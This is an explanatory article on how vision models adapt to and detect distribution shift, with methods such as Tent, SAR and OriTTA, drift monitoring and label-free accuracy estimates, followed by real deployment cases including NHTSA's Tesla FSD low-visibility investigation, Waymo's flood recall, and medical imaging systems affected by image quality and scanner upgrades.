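A vision model can adapt to some unknown shifts without labels if it receives many images from the new condition and the condition stays fairly steady. If the images arrive one at a time or in an unusual order, the same adaptation methods can reduce the model's accuracy to chance. Detecting that images look unfamiliar is easier than detecting that the model is getting them wrong.

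### Replacing the normalisation statistics

Test-time adaptation means adjusting a trained model during use, from the unlabelled images it is receiving. The simplest method changes only the normalisation layers. A network contains many channels, each of which responds to some pattern in the image, such as a vertical edge. Batch normalisation, a step in many networks, rescales a channel's response x to

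x̂ = (x − μ) / σ

where μ is the channel's average response and σ is its standard deviation, both calculated from the training images.

Suppose a channel's average response to clear photographs is 10, with a standard deviation of 2. A strong edge produces a response of 14, which is rescaled to (14 − 10)/2 = 2. Mist halves every response, so the same edge produces 7, which is rescaled to (7 − 10)/2 = −1.5, a value that normally indicates a weak edge. But the channel's average in mist is 5 and its standard deviation is 1, so rescaling with these new statistics gives (7 − 5)/1 = 2, the same as in clear weather.

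Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested this replacement on ImageNet-C in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. It raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7% and helped all 25 networks tested from a standard library. It also lowered the mean corruption error of a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from 53.6% to 45.4%, so adaptation can add to the protection from augmentation.

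With only a few new images, the new statistics are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues blend them with the old ones:

μ̄ = (N·μ_train + n·μ_new) / (N + n)

Here n is the number of new images, and a larger N gives more weight to the training statistics. With N = 16, a single new image has a weight of 1/17. Eight images were enough for most of the improvement.

The method stopped helping when the team shuffled the corruptions together, because no single set of statistics suits both fog and noise. It also didn't help networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and made the largest one slightly worse. On ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs chosen because they fool ImageNet models, the error rate stayed above 99%. Rescaling can restore a useful feature that mist has weakened, but it can't help a model that relies on the wrong features.

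### Making the model more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a second step. After rescaling, a normalisation layer outputs γx̂ + β, where γ and β are numbers learned in training. They make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Tent replaces the statistics and then adjusts γ and β to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. Entropy is high when the model is unsure and zero when it gives one class a probability of 1.

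With two classes, "car" and "no car", a prediction of 0.6 for "car" has an entropy of 0.67, using natural logarithms, and a prediction of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.33. Tent lowers entropy, so it pushes 0.6 towards 0.9. But entropy measures how sure the model is, not whether it is correct, so a prediction of 0.1 also has an entropy of 0.33. If the model gives a real car a probability of 0.4, Tent pushes it towards 0.1.

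Tent can still improve accuracy because all the images share the same γ and β. If most predictions are already on the right side of 0.5, a change that strengthens them may also correct some of the wrong ones. On ImageNet-C, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for new statistics alone. For a network trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, Tent reduced the error rate from 18.2% to 10.0%. When the training and test datasets were swapped, it raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

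Tent can also do slight harm when the model is already accurate. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports that on a few such mild corruptions, Tent did slightly more damage than new statistics alone.

### Small batches, sorted images and collapse

These methods work on batches, often of 64 images or more. The batch average is misleading when every image shows the same class. If every image in the mist example contains the strong edge, the average becomes 7 and the rescaled response becomes 0, so the evidence for the edge disappears.

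Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, measured the damage on ImageNet-C at its highest severity. They also tested a vision transformer with layer normalisation, which calculates its statistics within each image and so does not depend on the batch. The table shows average accuracy, including results for SAR, their own method.

| Order of images | ResNet-50, unadapted | ResNet-50, Tent | Transformer, unadapted | Transformer, Tent | Transformer, SAR |
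|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 18.0% | 0.1% | 29.9% | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| Sorted by class | 18.0% | 2.1% | 29.9% | 47.3% | 58.0% |
| 15 corruptions mixed | 18.0% | 2.3% | 29.9% | 16.5% | 57.1% |

With 1,000 classes, 0.1% is chance level. The transformer's average also hides large differences between conditions. When images arrived one at a time, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy in fog from 47% to 66% but lowered it in frost from 27% to 17%.

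Much of the remaining damage comes from collapse, in which the model gives every image the same label. Tent minimizes entropy, and a model that collapses with complete confidence reaches the minimum of zero. Collapse can start when a confident error changes γ and β in a way that makes similar errors more likely on the next images. Those errors then change γ and β further.

SAR ignores images with very high entropy and looks for parameter values where small changes have little effect. It also restores the original model if average entropy becomes suspiciously low. The reset is needed because entropy can fall either when adaptation succeeds or when the model collapses.

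Resetting the model after every image avoids these problems, but it is slow. MEMO, which adapts to several altered copies of one image and then resets, raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.0% to 23.9% with images arriving one at a time. On a network of similar size, it took about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with about 2 milliseconds for Tent.

### Recent methods

Small batches are still a problem for newer models. *CAMA* (2026) adapts vision-language models and includes a correction for small batches. On small, corrupted photographs, this correction improved accuracy by 0.5 points with batches of 16 images and by 7.0 points with batches of four.

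Collapse is also still common. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran seven methods 100 times each on ImageNet-C's heaviest fog, processing one image at a time and shuffling the images randomly for each run. They used a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which also avoids batch statistics, and counted a run as collapsed if accuracy fell below 5%.

| Method | Average accuracy in fog | Runs that collapsed |
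|---|---|---|
| Tent | 1.5% | 100% |
| DeYO | 21.0% | 66% |
| SaTeen | 23.6% | 62% |
| SAR | 33.2% | 0% |
| ReCAP | 39.2% | 33% |
| EATA | 46.2% | 0% |
| OriTTA | 59.0% | 0% |

In Niu and colleagues' tests, the same type of network scored 33.6% in this fog without any adaptation, so SAR was stable here but brought no improvement. ReCAP had a better average than SAR, but a developer using it would have had a one-in-three chance of ending up with a useless model.

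Hwang and colleagues' own method, OriTTA, uses the trained classifier before deployment to calculate where the features of each class should lie. During use, it learns only from images whose features fall near the expected place for their predicted class. It also stores one image for each predicted class and regularly reclassifies the stored images. If more than a quarter of them receive the same label, it restores the original model.

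Adapting to a sequence of changes is harder than adapting to a single one. When the network went through all 15 corruptions without a scheduled reset, OriTTA's average accuracy fell from 49.6% to 40.8%. The other six methods scored between 1.3% and 27.3%, all below the 30.6% that Niu and colleagues measured for the unadapted network. The results depended heavily on the network. On a vision transformer, all seven methods scored between 48% and 63% in the same test, well above the transformer's unadapted accuracy.

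These are simulated corruptions at maximum severity, and each one lasted 50,000 images, or about 28 minutes of video at 30 frames per second. A car entering a tunnel may have only a few seconds to adapt, and its successive frames show nearly the same scene.

If the new condition lasts for weeks, developers can collect unlabelled images and adapt the model more carefully offline. *SimROD* (Ramamonjison, Banitalebi-Dehkordi and colleagues, 2021) does this for object detectors. A large detector adapts first and labels the new images, and a smaller detector then trains on those labels. Each training picture combines crops from several images, at least one of which has correct labels. This limits the harm from the large detector's mistakes. The method improved robustness to corruptions by 15% to 25% on one dataset but only 5% to 6% on two others, one of them of street scenes.

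### Correcting for a scanner from one slide

A pathology slide contains many regions that passed through the same scanner. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, use this in a method called SLIDERULER, which corrects the features of one region by looking at the others:

1. **Compare.** For each of the other regions, the program finds similar tissue in a bank of images from a reference scanner and records how the features differ.
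2. **Summarise.** It takes the median of these differences.
3. **Correct.** A formula converts the median into a predicted shift for the region of interest, and the program subtracts that shift from the region's features.

The method needs only one scan of the new slide and works even if the scanner is unknown. But deriving the formula, like training ScanGen, requires collecting paired rescans first.

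Hou and Huang tested two foundation models on SCORPION, a set of slides scanned on five scanners. SLIDERULER reduced the average distance between a region's features and its features from the reference scanner by 38.5% for one model and 21.1% for the other. When they left the test scanner out of training, the reductions were 25.6% and 16.3%. The second pair of figures is a better estimate of performance on an unfamiliar scanner, though one with a new kind of sensor could differ from these five more than they differ from one another.

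Most of the improvement remained when the regions came from another slide on the same scanner, and using the same slide accounted for only 6.3% to 8.9% of it. A hospital might therefore learn most of the correction from any slides it had already scanned with that scanner. For one of the models, a simpler correction that ignored the other regions reduced the average distance to the reference more than SLIDERULER did. But with an unfamiliar scanner, the simpler correction moved about 20% of regions noticeably further from the reference, compared with 3% for SLIDERULER.

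Hou and Huang did not test diagnoses on real slides, so, as with SPECTRA, the correction may also remove useful biological information.

### Unusual images and wrong answers

A system that can't adapt safely may still be able to ask for help. The simplest detector flags an image if the model's highest class probability is below a threshold. A feature-distance detector instead measures how far an image's features g(x) are from those of the nearest training image x_i:

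d(x) = min_i ‖g(x) − g(x_i)‖

The confidence score is meant to identify wrong answers, while the distance identifies unusual images. Suppose a car's vision model has never trained on rainy images but handles 950 of 1,000 correctly. A distance-based detector that flags all 1,000 catches the 50 failures, but 95% of its warnings are false alarms, and a driver would soon ignore them.

Confidence has the opposite weakness, because a model can be sure of a wrong answer. But when Baek and colleagues tested models on photographs of a screen, confidence indicated mistakes better than newer detectors that excel at spotting unfamiliar objects.

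Neither score can reveal a car that fog has completely hidden, but a distance detector may still flag the dense fog. The system can then slow down or hand over control without determining whether any particular answer is wrong.

### Watching for drift

A shift too small to notice in one image may be obvious across hundreds. Drift monitoring compares the average of some measurement, such as a feature or a confidence score, with its average in the training data. If the measurement has a standard deviation of σ, its average over n independent images has a standard deviation of σ/√n. A new scanner that moves a feature by 0.5σ is hard to notice on one slide, because ordinary slides differ from one another by more than that. Over 100 slides, the standard deviation of the average is only 0.1σ, so the same shift is five times as large.

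This suits a hospital better than a car, because a hospital can wait a day for 100 slides. A car's camera records 100 video frames in about three seconds, but the frames are so alike that they contain much less information than 100 separate scenes.

A monitor can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong with the images. If a clinic starts treating more cancer patients, the average features change even if the model is just as accurate for each type of patient. If engineers update the comparison data every week, the monitor may miss dirt that builds up on a lens over a year, because each week's images look much like those from the week before.

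### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital that sees a shift will want to know how much accuracy it has lost. Schneider and colleagues found that the distance between old and new normalisation statistics was a useful guide. For a single channel with roughly bell-shaped responses, the squared distance is

W² = (μ_new − μ_train)² + (σ_new − σ_train)²

Averaged over the network, this distance rose with the error rate. A line fitted to examples of one corruption predicted accuracy on that corruption to within 1 or 2 points on average. When applied to other corruptions in the same category, such as other kinds of blur, the line was off by about 5 to 15 points. The estimate is therefore least accurate for the unseen shifts that developers most need it for.

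Another approach is to estimate the model's accuracy from its average confidence. The gap between the two cannot exceed the expected calibration error, so for the YOLO detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested, the estimate would have been within 3 percentage points of the share of boxes that were correct. The estimate could have been much further off for DETR, and it would not have accounted for objects that the detectors missed.

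Engineers can also compare the answers of two models. If they disagree on a share d of the images, at least one is wrong on each of those, so

error₁ + error₂ ≥ d

and their average error is at least d/2. The same bound applies to one model and two scanners. If a tenth of patients get a different HER2 result when a laboratory rescans their slides, the results are wrong at least 5% of the time on average. A laboratory can find this out from a few hundred rescans without a pathologist's labels.

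The bound can be far below the true error because two models may share a mistake. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50s disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet photographs, which implies an average error of at least 25.5%, but their actual error was about 74%. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes AETTA, a related method that compares a single model's answers when random parts of the network are switched off. These answers come from one set of parameters, so they may share even more mistakes.

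Adaptation makes all these estimates harder to use. Tent raises confidence whether or not accuracy improves, and two collapsed models that give the same label to every image agree perfectly. A developer who adapts a model should keep an unchanged copy for comparison and test both regularly on a small set of labelled images.

### Changing the camera settings

Sometimes a system can capture a better image instead of adapting the model. Baek and colleagues photographed each picture on their screen with the camera's automatic exposure and with 27 combinations of manual settings. The table shows accuracy for four models of very different sizes.

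| Model | Parameters | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 million | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 million | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

The smallest model with the best camera setting beat OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure. Some of the photographs that models classified best looked too bright to people, so a camera designed for human viewers may not suit a classifier.

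The researchers used the correct labels to identify the best setting afterwards, so the last column shows what a perfect choice could achieve. A working controller would have to choose without labels. It could take several photographs and keep the one with the most confident prediction, but that prediction might be wrong. The bright screen in a dark room may also have caused larger errors in the automatic exposure than an ordinary scene would.

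Movement limits how long a controller can make the exposure at night. Lengthening it from 1/60 to 1/15 of a second collects four times as much light, which halves the random noise relative to the signal. But a cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second then moves 33 centimetres during the exposure instead of 8, which blurs the picture. Raising the gain instead avoids the blur but amplifies the noise along with the signal. In fog, a longer exposure brightens the car and the haze in front of it equally, so it does not restore the lost contrast.

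### Adding radar or a laser scanner

Other sensors can supply information that the camera did not receive. A laser scanner, or lidar, provides its own light, so it works in darkness. Fog, however, weakens that light both on the way to the object and on the way back. In the earlier example, with a visibility of 100 metres, about 22% of the light from a car 50 metres away gets through. If fog dims the laser about as much as visible light, the returning signal falls to 0.22², or about 5%, of its strength in clear air. The droplets also reflect some of the laser light, which can produce false readings.

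Radar is useful in fog because its waves are a few millimetres long and pass through it with little loss. But its picture is much coarser than a camera's, and it can't show the colour of a traffic light. How much accuracy radar adds to a particular detector depends on how the software combines the sensors.

A combined model can have the same problem as the toy model with two settings. In clear weather, the camera and the radar usually agree about whether there is a car ahead, so the training data don't show which to trust when they differ. Suppose each gives 1 for a car and −1 for an empty road, and the model averages them. If fog hides a car from the camera but not from the radar, the camera gives −1 and the radar gives 1, so the average is 0, which favors neither answer. Developers can blank or degrade the camera image in some training examples, but this is a form of data augmentation and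 has the same limits.

Extra sensors also help less if they fail together. If a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of pedestrians independently, the two together miss only 1%. If heavy snow hides the same 10% from both, together they still miss 10%.

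## What has happened when systems in use met conditions they could not handle?

Most well-documented failures happened in conditions that developers had foreseen, such as sun glare, fog and flooded roads. Some systems gave no timely warning that their images had become unreliable. One car detected deep water and drove into it anyway.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

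In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, began investigating collisions involving Tesla's FSD system in reduced visibility. NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covered about 2.4 million vehicles. The agency started with four crashes, including one in which a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to the CarComplaints.com article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

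In March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. The new document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, which caused one death and one injury. The agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes of this kind. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

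A late warning can be almost as bad as none. A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) needs about 52 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared. If the alert comes 100 metres from a stopped vehicle, the driver has 48 metres, or 1.9 seconds, to look up, understand it and start braking. If it comes at 60 metres, the driver has 0.3 seconds, which is too little time for anyone to react.

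Nine crashes can't show how often FSD fails in fog, because the agency has not published how far the cars drove in fog or how often people crash in the same conditions. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all the crashes in a uniform way, so the true number may be higher.

Tesla started developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The agency has doubts about the updated system too, and in March 2026 it still didn't know which cars had it.

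NHTSA notes that Tesla also claimed, on an earnings call in April 2025, that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of image quality from glare. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw signal instead of a processed picture. That could help if processing discards detail that the sensor recorded, but it could not restore detail where the sun had saturated the sensor. It would also help less in dense fog, which removes most of the contrast before the light reaches the lens.

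### What the agency asked Tesla

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, sent to Tesla in July 2026, describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common" conditions. More than two years before the fatal crash, Tesla had built a system to detect poor visibility, so it had foreseen these conditions. But a foreseen condition can still be missing from the training data, or appear there only in mild forms.

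NHTSA therefore asks how many images of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test two versions of its "Vision Failsafe". It also asks how often each version raised correct and false alarms, and which conditions the system cannot recognise. The answers would help show whether the failures came from missing examples, a badly chosen alarm threshold or something else. A visibility detector also learns from examples, so it can fail in unfamiliar fog for the same reasons as an object detector.

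In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A quieter alert annoys drivers less when it is false, but someone looking away from the screen is more likely to miss it. NHTSA asks Tesla to explain the change and provide any evidence of how it affected safety. It also asks about updates that reduced unnecessary braking, because such updates can work by making the system less sensitive to real danger.

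The agency wants to know whether Tesla's public statements match what the system can do. It quotes Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which he posted in reply to someone who said the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes this has less reason to watch the road in fog, when the software most needs supervision.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The investigation was apparently still open in December, with no recall. Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment on the March upgrade, according to Transport Topics' version of the story.

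### Waymo's cars and flooded roads

Waymo runs taxis without drivers, so no one behind the wheel can take over when a car gets into difficulty. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars entered a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and the current carried it away. KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026) reports that 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain fell at the city's airport that day.

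In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo told NHTSA that one of its cars detected "potentially untraversable" flood water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit and continued at reduced speed. Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow down but not stop for such water on faster roads, and recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software.

The failure was at least partly in how the software responded to the hazard. It had already recognised the hazard, so more training images of puddles might not have helped. But it may not have determined how deep the water was. Muddy water hides the road, so a shallow flood and a deep one can look the same to a camera.

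A car can still make a reasonable choice without knowing the depth. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, F the cost of driving into deep water and B the cost of blocking the road for no reason. Continuing has an expected cost of pF and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, so the car should stop when

p > B / (B + F)

If driving into deep water is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever p is above 1%. It would then often stop for water it could have crossed. This may have happened in Austin in early May, when a Waymo blocked traffic beside a flooded stretch of road. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that human drivers in the next lane got through easily (*Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*).

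Flooding was also a known shift for Waymo. Waymo (2022) had described how fog, dirt on the sensors and reflections from wet roads affect its cars. In December 2025, it paused its San Francisco service because of a flash-flood warning (KTVU, *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*).

A later incident in Atlanta suggests that detection may sometimes fail as well. Rachael Knudsen, a newspaper videographer, was in a Waymo that got stuck in water three times on one journey. She said it drove into one flooded road at normal speed, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). If she judged the speed correctly, the car either failed to detect the water or classified it as safe to cross. She also said that cars in the left lane were getting through more easily when the Waymo drove into the deeper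 water on the right. The movement of other cars is useful evidence of depth, which a system that only classifies the water's surface would ignore.

### Keeping cars out of dangerous conditions

An automated system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developer intends it to operate, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. If the software handles a condition badly, the quickest remedy is often to remove that condition from the domain.

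On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. It owns every affected vehicle, so it could apply these interim limits to all of them at once. On 11 May, NHTSA noted in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and asked it to describe that remedy in an amended report.

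Such limits work only if the company learns of the danger in time. Waymo had already introduced the limits when its cars got stuck in Atlanta. It told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the storm was unpredicted and that the flooding began before the weather service issued an advisory. The company did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict. In such cases, the car still has to recognise the water and stop.

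San Francisco flooded on 18 November 2026, when almost as much rain fell in one day as the city usually gets in all of November. Waymo had monitored the storm and reduced its fleet, but at least five of its cars got stuck, according to the mayor's count in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m. It is unclear from the reports how many of the cars had broken down and how many had stopped deliberately. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one as disabled and another as temporarily blocking an intersection.

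Reducing the fleet means fewer cars can get stuck, but it doesn't help the cars still on the road. When forecasters predicted more heavy rain five days later, Waymo stopped the whole service at 4 a.m., before the storms. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The policy is sensible, but people lose the service in the week when walking or waiting for a bus is most unpleasant.

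Regulators can also restrict a domain after approving its expansion. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an expansion of Waymo's domain in November 2025. A year later, the department barred Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways because of incidents involving construction sites and emergency vehicles. Waymo then took its taxis off freeways in every state.

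Tesla leaves more of this decision to the driver. In one of the posts the agency quotes, Tesla wrote that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". The visibility warning is therefore far more important, because the car can enter almost any condition and the driver must notice when it should not continue.

### Calling a human

A driverless car can request help from remote staff, who can often resolve a problem that the software can't. In Atlanta, Waymo's staff twice reversed Knudsen's car out of the water. In the San Francisco flood, they needed half an hour to move one passenger's car to the right-hand lane.

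Asking staff for help works best when few cars need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco and affected nearly a third of the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but the cars sometimes asked staff to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests piled up and some cars waited in the road for an answer, according to the company's statement in InsideEVs.

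The backlog can grow quickly. Suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute, which is plenty on a normal day, and an outage produces 50 a minute. The queue grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour it contains 300 requests, and the next car has to wait seven and a half minutes. Each waiting car can also hold up traffic, including other Waymos.

A dark traffic light is more a change in the world than in image quality, but fog or a flood would create the same problem. Weather affects many cars in a city at once, so a company that staffs for average demand will have too few people when it needs them most.

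### Refusing an image

Google's system for detecting diabetic damage in photographs of the retina gave no result when an image's quality was too low. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines its use in 11 Thai clinics. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or about 21%.

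Lighting was a major cause of refused images. Pupils open wider in the dark, which lets more of the camera's light reach the retina, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. Nurses elsewhere took photographs in rooms with the lights on. Some were frustrated when the system refused a slightly blurred image that they thought they could read themselves.

Refusing was probably safer than guessing, but it created work for nurses and their patients. A nurse could try another photograph, which took time in a busy clinic. If the system still refused, the patient had to see an eye specialist, possibly on another day and at another clinic, even if the eye was healthy. Google's team later changed the procedure so that specialists first reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's medical records.

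The developers had expected some poor images and built the system to reject them, but they underestimated how many the clinics would produce. A test on good photographs can show that a model is accurate without showing that it will be useful, because the test leaves out patients whose photographs the system would reject.

### Testing again at each site

A software upgrade on a medical scanner is closer to an unknown shift. Model developers expect upgrades but may not know how the next one will change the images.

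*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of a commercial breast-cancer model on stored images from a British screening programme. At the threshold chosen in advance, the model would have recalled 48% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5% that the programme had recalled. A threshold set for the site reduced this to 13%. After a software upgrade on the X-ray machines, the model's recall rate roughly tripled, so the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version.

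The model did not make these decisions about real patients, so nobody had an unnecessary test because of it. But a hospital using it could have had the same problem after an ordinary upgrade. The pathology models that Thiringer and colleagues tested had a similar weakness when the scanner changed.

A rise in recalls is fairly easy to notice. If the rate goes from 10% to 30%, the change will be obvious among the first hundred women. Missed cancers take much longer to count. Suppose a hospital wants to confirm that the model finds 90% of cancers, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points either way. At the usual 95% confidence level, it needs about

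1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138 cancers

If screening finds cancer in 6 of every 1,000 women, the hospital would have to screen about 23,000 women to collect about 140 cancers, and by then the manufacturer might have released another upgrade. Testing on a library of earlier cases with known diagnoses is faster, but the old software produced those images. To test the new version properly, a hospital needs either the original raw data, which it can reprocess with the new software, or recent cases pooled from other hospitals that have already upgraded.
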